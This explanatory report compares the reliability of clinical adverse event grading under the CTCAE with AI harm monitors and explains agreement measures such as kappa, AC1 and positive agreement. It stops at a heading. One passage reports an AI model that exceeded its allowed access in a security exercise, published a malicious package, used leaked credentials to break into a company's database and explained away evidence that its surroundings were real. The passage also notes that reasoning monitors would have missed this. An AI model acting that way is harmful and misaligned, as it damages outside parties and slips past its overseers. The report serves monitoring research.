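# What the reliability of clinical adverse event grading implies for AI harm monitors

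## How clinical harms are graded and how AI harm monitors work

An adverse event is an unwanted medical occurrence during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Examples include nausea after chemotherapy, an abnormal blood result that the patient never feels, and an accidental injury while the patient is taking a trial drug. In cancer trials, staff record these events using the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), a standard list and severity scale that the US National Cancer Institute maintains. The first version appeared in 1983. Before then, clinicians each used their own terms and grades, which made trials hard to compare, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*.

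AI developers now have a similar problem recording and grading harm. An AI harm monitor is an automated system that reads model outputs, agent transcripts or incident reports and flags or grades harm. An agent transcript is the log of an AI system that acts step by step, for instance by running code or using websites. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) has already made the comparison with medicine. It argued for adverse event reporting systems for AI because even a perfectly designed safety policy will let some harms through.

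### What a CTCAE entry contains

Each entry in the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) has a name (the "term"), usually a short definition, sometimes a note pointing to neighbouring terms, and up to five grades, which are steps on a severity scale. Each grade has a general meaning and a specific description for each term. Here is the entry for diarrhea, lightly paraphrased and without the wording for children and for patients with a surgical opening in the bowel.

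| Grade | General meaning | Diarrhea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild | Change in consistency or frequency |
| 2 | Moderate | 4 to 6 more stools a day than the patient's baseline; or trouble with tasks such as shopping, cooking or managing money |
| 3 | Severe, but not immediately life-threatening | 7 or more extra stools a day; or a need for hospital care or intravenous treatment; or trouble with bathing, dressing or using the toilet |
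| 4 | Life-threatening | Life-threatening consequences; or a need for urgent intervention |
| 5 | Death | Death |

A patient gets the highest grade for which they match at least one item. Someone with five extra stools a day who needs a drip has grade 3 diarrhea, not grade 2. The rule can have odd effects. The National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting* illustrates the rule with fatigue. Fatigue that rest does not relieve appears under both grade 2 and grade 3, so every patient with it gets grade 3, even those who can wash and dress without help.

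Some terms are graded by a measurement. Grade 2 anemia, for example, means a hemoglobin level between 8.0 and 10.0 grams per decilitre. Other terms are graded by judging how the event affects the patient's daily life. Not every term has all five grades. Febrile neutropenia, a fever in a patient with very few infection-fighting white blood cells, starts at grade 3.

Published trials often report grades that do not exist for the event being graded. Zhang, Liang and Tannock (2016), in *Use and misuse of common terminology criteria for adverse events*, checked 166 publications of large cancer trials against version 3.0 of the criteria. Of the 91 that reported febrile neutropenia, 35 gave it a grade of 1 or 2, which version 3.0 does not include for that event. Overall, 47% of the publications contained at least one misreported grade. This probably underestimates the errors, since the method catches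 only impossible grades and would miss a grade 2 that should have been a grade 3.

The current version of the CTCAE is 6.0, published on 22 July 2025. The National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE v6.0 Implementation FAQs* (2025) allowed trials outside the institute's own programmes to adopt it immediately. Trials inside those programmes that already report in version 5.0, from 2017, will keep using it until they end. New ones will use 6.0 after an update to the trial database software, which the institute tentatively scheduled for July 2026. *Adverse Event Reporting* (2026), a set of training slides from the cancer trial network SWOG, lists version 5.0 for current trials and 6.0 for new ones later in the year. Because both versions are in use in 2026, anyone who pools results across trials has to translate between them.

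### From event to report

Suppose a woman on a trial drug starts having five more bowel movements a day than usual. This event enters the record only if somebody notices it. *Adverse Event Reporting* (Lansford and McCartney, 2025), a training session for staff on cancer trials, describes how staff should look for such events. At each visit, the research nurse or coordinator and the treating physician check for anything new since the last visit. They ask open-ended questions, examine the patient, and read her diary and any notes from other clinics. They also need to know her baseline, because the diarrhea grade depends on how many extra stools she has, not the total.

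Next, staff choose a term, which should be a diagnosis rather than its symptoms. For example, they would record cough, congestion, fever and a runny nose as one upper respiratory infection. If the woman's doctors find that an inflamed colon is causing her diarrhea, the right term may be colitis, which has different grade descriptions. Otherwise, staff record grade 2 diarrhea.

The physician also judges how likely it is that the treatment caused the event, choosing one of five levels of attribution: unrelated, unlikely, possible, probable or definite. This judgement is separate from the grade, which records only that something happened and how bad it was. Under the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Guidelines for Investigators* (2024), the sponsor, the organisation legally responsible for the trial, makes the final attribution for serious events.

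"Serious" is a technical term here, with a different meaning from "severe". A serious event leads to death, immediate danger to life, a hospital stay of at least a day, lasting incapacity or a birth defect, or may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. Serious events can trigger an expedited report, which in some trials means a notice within 24 hours and a full account within five or ten days. A severe (grade 3) drop in blood platelets is serious only if it meets one of these criteria. The woman's grade 2 diarrhea would be a routine entry in the trial database, unless hers was one of the late-phase trials that collect only events of grade 3 and above centrally. In that case, the record would stay in her hospital's own files.

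Clinicians fill in the CTCAE based on their interpretation of the patient's experience. The National Cancer Institute also runs a companion questionnaire, the *PRO-CTCAE®*, which patients complete themselves. "PRO" stands for patient-reported outcome, a symptom report directly from the patient, without a clinician's interpretation. Lansford and McCartney tell staff not to convert questionnaire answers into CTCAE grades.

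Grades also guide treatment, so a wrong grade can lead to the wrong treatment. RuthAnn Gordon, a nurse leader at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, told ONS Voice, a publication for oncology nurses, that staff grade a symptom and then follow a standard algorithm for that grade.

### Classifiers, LLM judges and incident databases

A classifier sorts each text into fixed categories or gives it a score. It usually needs little enough compute to run on every text, and some classifiers block a response or an action before it takes effect. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted with a rubric, a written set of grading instructions. It needs more compute per text but can apply longer and subtler criteria. The two categories overlap, because a developer can also prompt a small language model to act as a classifier.

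Rubrics for LLM judges can closely resemble the CTCAE. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a judge grades chatbots' health advice from 0 to 5, with written examples at 1, 3 and 5. Suggesting a saline rinse is graded 1, while telling a patient to stop taking insulin is graded 5. An answer's overall grade is its worst grade in any category, because grades on an ordinal scale can't be meaningfully added.

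Scales for agents grade what the system did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) sets out seven levels for agents that an attacker tries to misuse:

- L0: no harmful effect
- L1: a harmful attempt that a control blocked
- L2: a reversible action that affected only the current user
- L3: an irreversible action that affected only the current user
- L4: an effect on another party, an external address or shared data
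- L5: an expansion of the agent's own access
- L6: a chain of completed harmful actions that escalates

A CTCAE grade describes the state of a patient, whereas these levels describe a type of action. An agent that permanently deletes all of its user's files gets an L3, a lower level than an agent that sends one trivial message to an outside address. That order makes some sense for security staff who worry about spread, but less for anyone trying to add up damage.

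Incident databases collect accounts of harm that has already become public, and do not examine model outputs directly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two: the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and other contributors build largely from media reports, and a monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, backed by 5,300 reports. A tool based on a language model classified every incident by cause and type of harm.

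### One conversation and one agent transcript

In some conversations, a user suspects that colleagues are spying on him and the chatbot confirms it, treating a technical glitch as proof. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of real conversations like this, found among 1.5 million that users had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. A language model acting as a classifier (Claude Haiku 4.5) screened out conversations irrelevant to the study, such as purely technical ones. In a validation test, it kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, and the rest of these never reached the grading stage.

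A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then acted as the judge. The term for this conversation is "reality distortion potential", and the grades are none, mild, moderate and severe. Confirming a delusion is graded severe. In place of the physician's attribution, which has no exact equivalent in the pipeline, the judge checked the text for signs that the harm had occurred, such as the user acting on the false belief. The final report was a set of rates, including the 0.076% of conversations that the judge graded severe for reality distortion potential.

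The agent transcript example is an incident from an alignment assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a cybersecurity exercise. The prompt ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's real database.

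Anthropic found this incident and two others in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. The scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with traces of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

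The Anthropic case also includes the later steps of the chain. The company settled on the terms "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and for grades it used colours from green to red, which it called a subjective assessment. In July it attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were explaining away evidence to the contrary, and it called the behaviour misaligned. It reported the incidents to the affected companies, the public and METR, an outside evaluator.

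### How far the two resemble each other

Both chains put harms on an ordered scale, and the events that matter most are rare in both. Both also depend on judgement from incomplete records. A nurse relies on what the patient remembers and chooses to mention, while a monitor relies on a transcript that can be misleading. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

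But a developer can easily rerun a model, whereas a physician can't replay a patient's week without the drug. The developer can put one transcript through the same judge a hundred times, or restart an agent halfway through a task with one fact changed. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 this way and found that stronger hints that the environment was real barely changed its actions, but that it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

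Monitors may also make the same errors as other models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, and estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Clinicians with the same training presumably make some of the same errors too, so monitors may differ from them only in degree.

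A transcript rarely shows what happened to the person afterwards. Trial staff follow an ongoing adverse event until it resolves, but a user who believes that his colleagues are spying on him may close the window and never mention it again. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and they treat 0.048%, the share of conversations in which reality distortion had visibly occurred, as a likely lower bound. Agent transcripts are somewhat better because they often record the effects on other computers, though not on the people who own them.

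### Four counts and the terms built on them

Suppose a company runs a monitor over 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are truly harmful. The base rate, the share of conversations that are truly harmful, is then 0.1%. This is a realistic order of magnitude for severe harm, going by the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues report, although their figure relies on a judge's severity grades, which may be wrong.

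The monitor has a sensitivity (called recall in machine learning) of 80%, so it flags 80% of the truly harmful conversations and misses the other 20%. Its specificity is 99%, so it leaves 99% of the harmless conversations unflagged and wrongly flags the other 1%.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 caught | 9,990 false alarms | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 missed | 989,010 correctly left alone | 989,210 |
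| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, known in medicine as positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. Here, 800 of the 10,790 flagged conversations are harmful, so precision is about 7.4%. Most flags are false alarms even though the monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations.

All four counts depend on knowing which 1,000 conversations are truly harmful. In practice, that knowledge comes from people who read and grade the cases. People have done this in medicine for decades, and trained clinicians often disagree.

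## How much clinicians disagree about the same patient

Few researchers have checked whether two clinicians would give the same patient the same grade. Expert panels wrote the CTCAE by consensus, without formally testing its reliability. In *Evaluating the use of the EORTC patient-reported outcome measures*, Wintner, Giesinger and colleagues (2020) set out the plan for a large trial on the question. They knew of only two earlier studies of CTCAE ratings, and both had found moderate agreement.

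*Reliability of adverse symptom event reporting by clinicians* (Atkinson, Li and colleagues, 2011) used existing records to compare how two clinicians rated each of 393 chemotherapy patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Patients there routinely saw one clinician in a visit room and a second when they checked in at the chemotherapy suite. Each clinician filled in a paper form that listed the CTCAE grades and their definitions, without access to the other's form. The two ratings were 68 minutes apart on average, and the clinicians did not know that anyone would compare them.

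The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between patients rather than from raters or error. An ICC of 1 would mean the two clinicians always matched. The values ranged from 0.46 for vomiting to 0.71 for neuropathy, nerve damage that causes numbness or tingling. They stayed about the same over six visits in the 132 patients with enough data. Agreement did not differ detectably between pairs of nurses and pairs of a physician and a nurse. It also looked no better for the 99 patients in clinical trials, where staff are supposed to record side effects with special care. The ICC for fatigue in that group was only 0.37, though the estimate is very uncertain because there were so few patients.

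### A randomised trial in ten countries

The planned trial ran from February 2020 to December 2024 at 11 hospitals in ten countries. *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data* (Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,013 adults having chemotherapy, immunotherapy or radiotherapy who had scored their recent symptoms or problems at 3 or more out of 10.

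Each patient first answered 46 questions from questionnaires by the EORTC, a European cancer research organisation. Two oncologists or specially trained nurses then saw the patient separately on the same day and graded 17 symptoms, with the CTCAE definitions on screen. For 501 randomly chosen patients, the screen also showed the patient's own answers next to each symptom, and a red bar marked any score above a threshold for clinical importance. For the other 512 patients, the control group, raters saw only the CTCAE definitions. The raters had at least a year of oncology experience but got no special training in grading for the trial.

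The table gives the ICC for every symptom, with Atkinson and colleagues' values where the two studies overlap.

| Symptom | Atkinson and colleagues | Wintner and colleagues, without patient's answers | Wintner and colleagues, with patient's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory impairment | | 0.465 | 0.641 |
| Concentration impairment | | 0.479 | 0.636 |
| Depression | | 0.519 | 0.645 |
| Irritability | | 0.550 | 0.711 |
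| Anxiety | | 0.581 | 0.690 |
| Fatigue | 0.50 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| Insomnia | | 0.610 | 0.697 |
| Breathlessness | 0.69 | 0.633 | 0.763 |
| Vomiting | 0.46 | 0.638 | 0.769 |
| Loss of appetite | | 0.660 | 0.746 |
| Rash | | 0.677 | 0.730 |
| Itching | | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| Constipation | 0.48 | 0.699 | 0.793 |
| Nausea | 0.52 | 0.742 | 0.788 |
| Diarrhea | 0.58 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Neuropathy | 0.71 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
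| Pain | | 0.801 | 0.796 |

Even without the patient's answers, six of the seven shared symptoms had higher ICCs than at Memorial Sloan Kettering. This may be partly because the raters in the trial knew researchers were studying their grades.

Showing raters the patient's answers raised reliability for 13 of the 17 symptoms. The largest gains were for memory impairment, irritability and concentration impairment. Reliability did not clearly change for fatigue, pain and neuropathy, and it fell for diarrhea.

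Much of the gain seems to come from both raters noticing mild problems they would otherwise have missed. For memory impairment, the share of patients who got identical grades rose only from 72% to 73%. But the share both raters put at grade 1 rose from 15% to 23%, and the share both put below grade 1 fell from 55% to 46%.

It is harder to tell whether the grades also became more accurate, because two raters who see the same red bar have a reason to agree even if the bar is wrong. Wintner and colleagues acknowledged in their plan that adverse event grades have no gold standard, so they used agreement between raters as a stand-in for accuracy.

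Wintner and colleagues think agreement on diarrhea got worse because its CTCAE entry was already fairly objective, since raters mostly count stools and judge whether the patient needs treatment. The patient's answers may have added room for interpretation, and raters may have differed in how they combined those answers with the CTCAE criteria. This is plausible because the questionnaire asked how much diarrhea the patient had had, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much", which does not translate into a number of stools.

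But the drop may not be a real effect. Raters gave identical diarrhea grades to 84% of patients in the control group and 85% in the other group, and gaps of two or more grades were slightly rarer with the patient's answers (13 pairs against 17). An ICC also tends to fall when a sample contains fewer extreme cases, and raters agreed on grade 3 or 4 diarrhea for seven control patients but only one patient in the other group. The p-value of 0.013 was not corrected for testing 17 symptoms. If the patient's answers had no effect on agreement for any symptom, and the symptoms were independent, the chance of a drop this large in at least one of them would still be roughly one in five.

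### How large the gaps are

Most disagreements in the trial were between neighbouring grades, such as mild and moderate. In the control group, the two raters gave the same grade to 60% to 88% of patients, with the least agreement on anxiety and fatigue and the most on vomiting. They differed by two or more grades in about 2% to 7% of pairs of ratings, depending on the symptom.

These figures somewhat overstate agreement between raters, because many of the matching grades are for patients who did not have the symptom. Of the 453 control patients with matching grades for vomiting, both raters put 411 below grade 1. If we use Wintner and colleagues' published counts to exclude patients whom both raters put below grade 1, exact agreement drops to between 33% (depression) and 59% (pain), and gaps of two or more grades rise to between 5% (nausea) and 14% (breathlessness).

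Atkinson and colleagues did the same for their own patients and got worse results. Among patients who had a symptom according to at least one clinician, clinicians gave the same grade between 15% and 43% of the time. Their grades differed by two in 18% of these patients for constipation, 15% for vomiting and 8% for nausea, although the vomiting figure is based on only 20 patients. Atkinson and colleagues consider a two-grade gap enough to change treatment, for instance by triggering a lower dose of chemotherapy.

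Leaving out symptom-free patients is a harsh way to measure agreement, since recognising that a patient does not have a symptom is part of a clinician's job. The disagreement in the control group is probably tolerable in a trial that only has to estimate roughly how common severe nausea is. It matters more when a clinician is choosing a dose for one patient.

A one-grade disagreement also matters more at some points on the scale than at others. The choice between "below grade 1" and grade 1 determines whether the event is recorded, and the choice between grades 2 and 3 determines whether some late-phase trials collect it centrally.

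### Disagreement over the same text

In both of these studies, each clinician saw the patient separately, so some of the disagreement may reflect what the patient mentioned to each clinician rather than how the clinicians judged it. Fairchild, Tanksley and colleagues (2020), in *Interrater Reliability in Toxicity Identification*, removed this source of disagreement by giving two reviewers the same text. The researchers also looked at how symptoms are identified before anyone grades them.

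The reviewers, senior residents in radiation oncology at Duke University, read 100 randomly selected notes from weekly visits during radiotherapy and marked each CTCAE symptom as present, absent or not mentioned. The notes were short, with a median of 203 words, but the reviewers disagreed about at least one symptom in 93 of them. The median was four disagreements per note.

The reviewers disagreed about some very ordinary symptoms. After a third physician settled the disagreements, fatigue counted as present in 34 notes, but both reviewers had found it in only 15. Bladder inflammation counted as present in nine notes, but the two reviewers had never both marked it in the same note.

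Some of the disagreement arose because reviewers used different names for the same thing. Fairchild and colleagues built a thesaurus of overlapping terms and merged them, which raised kappa, a measure of agreement on categories corrected for chance, from 0.59 to 0.68. This gain is about a fifth of the gap between the original kappa and perfect agreement, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

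This study is probably the closest one here to the work of an AI harm monitor, which also reads a finished record and usually can't ask follow-up questions. But it is small, with only two reviewers, and neither had special training in extracting symptoms from notes.

### Why raters disagree

Many CTCAE entries rely on words that each rater has to interpret. In version 5.0, which the trial used, grade 2 insomnia is "moderate" difficulty falling asleep, staying asleep or waking early, and grade 3 is "severe" difficulty. The entry has no countable criterion, such as hours of lost sleep. Clinical notes also contain vague words, such as "minimal", which Fairchild and colleagues say reviewers can read differently.

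Vague wording can't be the whole explanation. The entry for pain is nearly as vague, since only the effect on daily activities separates the grades, but pain had the highest ICC in the control group. Wintner and colleagues suggest that staff assess pain and neuropathy more routinely than fatigue, so they have more practice with them. Pain grades also varied a lot from patient to patient, which probably raised the ICC.

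Numerical criteria can be ambiguous too. Dennis and Fawcett (2026), in *CTCAE v6.0*, describe the problems that arise when a computer grades laboratory results under the newest criteria. In one example, a liver enzyme has an upper limit of normal of 55 units, and a patient starts treatment at 280 units and later reaches 840. No grade fits this patient, because the grade 3 description seems to cover only patients who started at up to five times the normal limit, or 275 units. Such a case may never occur, and Dennis and Fawcett suspect a mistake in the wording. Until somebody fixes it, two programmers could reasonably handle the case differently.

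Another cause is that grades mix how bad a symptom is with what treatment it calls for. In the version 5.0 wording that the trial's raters saw, vomiting is grade 1 if it needs no intervention and grade 2 if it needs outpatient intravenous fluids or other medical treatment. Neither description mentions how often the patient vomits. Two physicians can agree on every fact about a patient and still choose different grades if one prescribes more readily. The National Cancer Institute kept the same basic approach in version 6.0, whose general guide to the grades still lists severity, treatment and effects on daily life as alternatives.

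The length of the CTCAE makes it harder to choose the right term. Fairchild and colleagues count 49 terms in the first version and 837 in version 5.0, though a training presentation by Ness (2025), *CTCAE v.6*, gives 790 for version 5.0. If a patient bleeds from the rectum after radiotherapy for prostate cancer, a reviewer could accurately record either "proctitis" or "rectal hemorrhage". Reviewers can't keep hundreds of terms in mind while reading a note, which may be why one reviewer kept marking bladder inflammation and the other never did.

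The National Cancer Institute has simplified part of this list. According to Ness, version 6.0 replaces rectal hemorrhage and three other terms for bleeding in the lower gut with two terms for blood in the stool, one for fresh blood and one for the black, tarry stools caused by digested blood. But it also adds "brain fog", although clinicians could already record forgetfulness as memory impairment or concentration impairment.

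Symptoms also come and go, while a CTCAE term has to be marked present or absent. Fairchild and colleagues give the example of a sore throat that began earlier in the week and had gone by the day of the visit. One reviewer could mark it as present and another as absent. A note that swallowing has "improved" doesn't establish whether the patient still has trouble. Change over time probably explains little of the disagreement at Memorial Sloan Kettering, because Atkinson and colleagues found no significant link between the ratings and the time between them.

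Finally, raters can't see many of the symptoms they grade. The five lowest ICCs in the control group were for memory, concentration, depression, irritability and anxiety, which clinicians learn about mainly by asking. The three largest gains from the patient's answers were also among these symptoms. Pain is again an exception, since clinicians can't see it either.

When clinicians have to rely on what a patient tells them, they seem to filter it through their own experience. Atkinson and colleagues list several possible reasons:

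- Visits are too short to explore every symptom.
- A clinician may compare the patient with others who are much sicker.
- A clinician may record a lower grade to justify continuing a treatment.
- Patients may play down symptoms to please the clinician or to stay in a study.

If these pressures affect clinicians to different degrees, their grades will differ even when the patient tells them the same thing. The rater's job may also matter. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring differences in symptomatic adverse events assessment between nurses and physicians*, had four nurses and three physicians at a hospital in Hebei, China, assess the same patients. The nurses detected more adverse events than the physicians, but the grades differed only for fatigue.

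### More specific criteria and training

If vague criteria cause some of the disagreement, more specific criteria and some training should reduce it. *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* (Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues, 2023) tested this in newborn intensive care units in Belgium, Canada, Japan and the United States. Two observers in each unit independently graded 30 adverse events using only the CTCAE's general descriptions of mild, moderate, severe and so on.

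The observers then took a 30-minute training module and received a scale written for newborns. The scale has separate criteria for 35 common events and a general table for all others. For pauses in breathing, for example, grade 1 is a pause that ends by itself, grade 2 is one that responds to stimulation or a brief increase in oxygen, and grade 4 includes an urgent need for a breathing tube. The observers in each unit used this scale to grade another 30 events.

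| Events | Identical grades before | Identical grades after | ICC before | ICC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 67 of 120 | 76 of 120 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Events with their own criteria | 50 of 85 | 57 of 86 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Events graded with the general table | 17 of 35 | 19 of 34 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Wintner and colleagues cite this study as showing that the ICC rose from 0.66 to 0.80. That overstates the benefit, because the 0.80 applies only to events with their own criteria. The ICC over all events rose by 0.03.

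The general table did badly. Observers gave identical grades slightly more often than before, but more of their disagreements were two grades wide, and the ICC fell by more than half. With only 34 events, a few unusual cases could account for much of this. *Development of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* (2019) reports that an earlier wording of the table reached a kappa of only 0.23 in a pilot test, and the developers then refined it.

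The ICC rose in the American and Canadian hospitals, did not change significantly in the Japanese one and fell in the Belgian one, where agreement had been unusually high at the start. Salaets and colleagues suspect that observers were especially careful early on because they knew they were in a study, which would hide some of the improvement.

Every observer got the training and the new scale together, so the study can't separate their effects. But the training covered both kinds of event, and the ICC improved only where the scale had specific criteria. This is a reason for an LLM judge's rubric to describe the grades separately for each kind of harm, as the judge of medical chatbots' advice does at three of its grades, rather than rely on one general severity scale.

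## How to measure agreement between raters

Measures of agreement can give very different values for the same ratings. The right measure depends on the kind of rating and, especially for harm monitors, on how rare the harm is.

### Yes/no flags

Suppose two monitors read the same 1,000 transcripts. Each flags 20, and they have 10 flagged transcripts in common.

| | Second monitor flags | Second monitor does not flag | Total |
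|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor flags | 10 (a) | 10 (b) | 20 |
| First monitor does not flag | 10 (c) | 970 (d) | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 (n) |

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases to which both raters give the same label:

$$p_o = \frac{a + d}{n}$$

Here the two monitors agree on 980 of 1,000 transcripts, or 98%. Two monitors that each flagged 20 transcripts at random would still agree on about 96%, because both would leave almost every transcript unflagged.

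Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = f_1 f_2 + (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2)$$

Here, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares of cases that the first and second rater flag. The formula for $p_e$ assumes that each rater keeps the same flag rate but flags independently of the other. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is about 0.49. Several other coefficients have the same form and differ mainly in how they define chance agreement, according to *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018).

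Now suppose that each monitor flags 500 transcripts and they have 490 in common. They still disagree about 20 transcripts, so raw agreement is again 98%. But chance agreement is now only 50%, so kappa is 0.96. The monitors' agreement exceeds chance by 48 of a possible 50 percentage points, compared with 1.92 of a possible 3.92 in the first case.

Positive agreement shows the difference more directly. It is the share of all flags that the other rater matched:

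$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Positive agreement is 50% in the first case and 98% in the second. It is probably the most useful single number for rare harms, because it excludes the 970 transcripts on which agreement was easy. However, it does not correct for chance. Two monitors that each flag half of all transcripts at random would have a positive agreement of about 50%, while two that each flag 2% at random would have about 2%.

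For this reason, anyone who compares two monitors should publish the two-by-two table and positive agreement. Readers can calculate all the other coefficients for yes/no flags from the table's four counts. The counts also show when there is little evidence. In the first example, the monitors flagged only 30 of the 1,000 transcripts between them, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.30 to 0.68.

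### How the mix of cases changes kappa

Kappa can change with how common harm is, even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Gwet (2008) derived this effect in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Suppose two monitors each classify 95% of harmful transcripts and 95% of harmless ones correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of transcripts, however common harm is. Kappa, however, is 0.81 if half of the transcripts are harmful and 0.25 if 2% are.

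A developer who tests two monitors on a balanced set and then runs them on ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, should expect kappa to fall. Kappas from sets with different base rates are not comparable. Kappa also falls when a finding is very common. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed about 53 of 60 eyes, and 52 of those agreements were a "yes". Kappa was 0.18. Splitting the 53 agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised it to 0.77.

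Gwet considers this a defect of kappa and proposes a different coefficient, AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for yes/no flags its chance term is

$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of cases that the two raters flag. (For $q$ categories, the term is $\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the average share of cases in category $k$.) Gwet's reasoning is that raters guess on some cases and get the rest right. If at least one rater guesses by flipping a fair coin, the two will agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings split. An even split implies a lot of guessing, and a very uneven one implies almost none.

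In the example with 20 flags each, the chance term is 0.0392 and AC1 is about 0.98. With 500 flags each, AC1 and kappa are both 0.96.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is also the probability that two independent raters with the same flag rate *disagree*. AC1 therefore subtracts less as flags get rarer, even though chance agreement rises, and it can be close to 1 for raters whose decisions are unrelated. Two monitors that each flagged 20 of the 1,000 transcripts at random would have an AC1 of about 0.96.

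That makes AC1 a poor choice for rare harms. A low kappa for a rare harm usually reflects a real problem with the flags, although Gwet is right that kappa does not measure the raters' accuracy alone. In the example with 2% harmful transcripts, each monitor flags about 68 out of 1,000. About 49 of each monitor's flags are false alarms, and the two monitors share only about 20 flags. Positive agreement is 30%, much closer to the kappa of 0.25 than to the AC1 of 0.89.

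### Patients and physicians

Massobrio, Attianese and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors*, reported both coefficients for 77 women at a hospital in Turin. Patients often take PARP inhibitors for many months after chemotherapy to keep the cancer from growing back. Each woman filled in a questionnaire about 12 symptoms right after a scheduled visit. The physicians recorded side effects as usual, without seeing the answers or knowing the study's specific aims.

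Kappa was at most 0.15 for all 12 symptoms, and AC1 was higher than kappa for eight of them. The table shows five of the symptoms, with raw and positive agreement calculated from the published counts.

| Symptom | Neither reported it | Physician only | Patient only | Both | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vomiting | 66 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 87% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 17% |
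| Cough | 58 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 77% | 0.08 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Decreased appetite | 50 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 65% | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0% |
| Nausea | 31 | 1 | 40 | 5 | 47% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Fatigue | 16 | 1 | 52 | 8 | 31% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 23% |

In this table, AC1 mostly reflects how many women did not have the symptom. The clearest example is decreased appetite, where AC1 is 0.51 even though physicians recorded none of the 27 cases that patients reported. AC1 is highest for vomiting and lowest for fatigue, although physicians and patients agreed on a slightly larger share of reported cases for fatigue than for vomiting.

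Some of the disagreement may come from the study's design. The physicians recorded only side effects they attributed to treatment. They also covered the past month, while the questionnaire covered the past week. The longer period should have given the physicians more to record, so it can't explain why they recorded so much less.

The numbers for severe side effects look even more like those of a harm monitor. *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses* (Huynh-Dagher, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,076 pairs of symptom ratings by patients and clinicians at a hospital near Paris, after converting the patients' answers to CTCAE-like grades. Patients reported a severe symptom 17 times and clinicians 12 times, but both did so in only one pair.

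Huynh-Dagher and colleagues correctly conclude that disagreements about severe side effects were rare, at 1.3% of all ratings, but severe side effects were also rare. In 28 cases, the patient, the clinician or both rated a side effect as severe, and they disagreed in 27 of them. The published counts give a raw agreement of 98.7%, an AC1 of 0.99, a kappa of 0.06 and a positive agreement of 7%. Patients and clinicians gave their ratings on different days, so some of the 27 disagreements may be due to symptoms that got better or worse in between.

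Many researchers translate coefficients into words using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". Vach and Gerke argue against applying this scale to AC1, since AC1 tends to be much higher than kappa. Massobrio and colleagues used a version of the scale for both coefficients, on which the same ratings of vomiting show "poor" agreement by kappa and "very good" agreement by AC1.

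### Ordered grades

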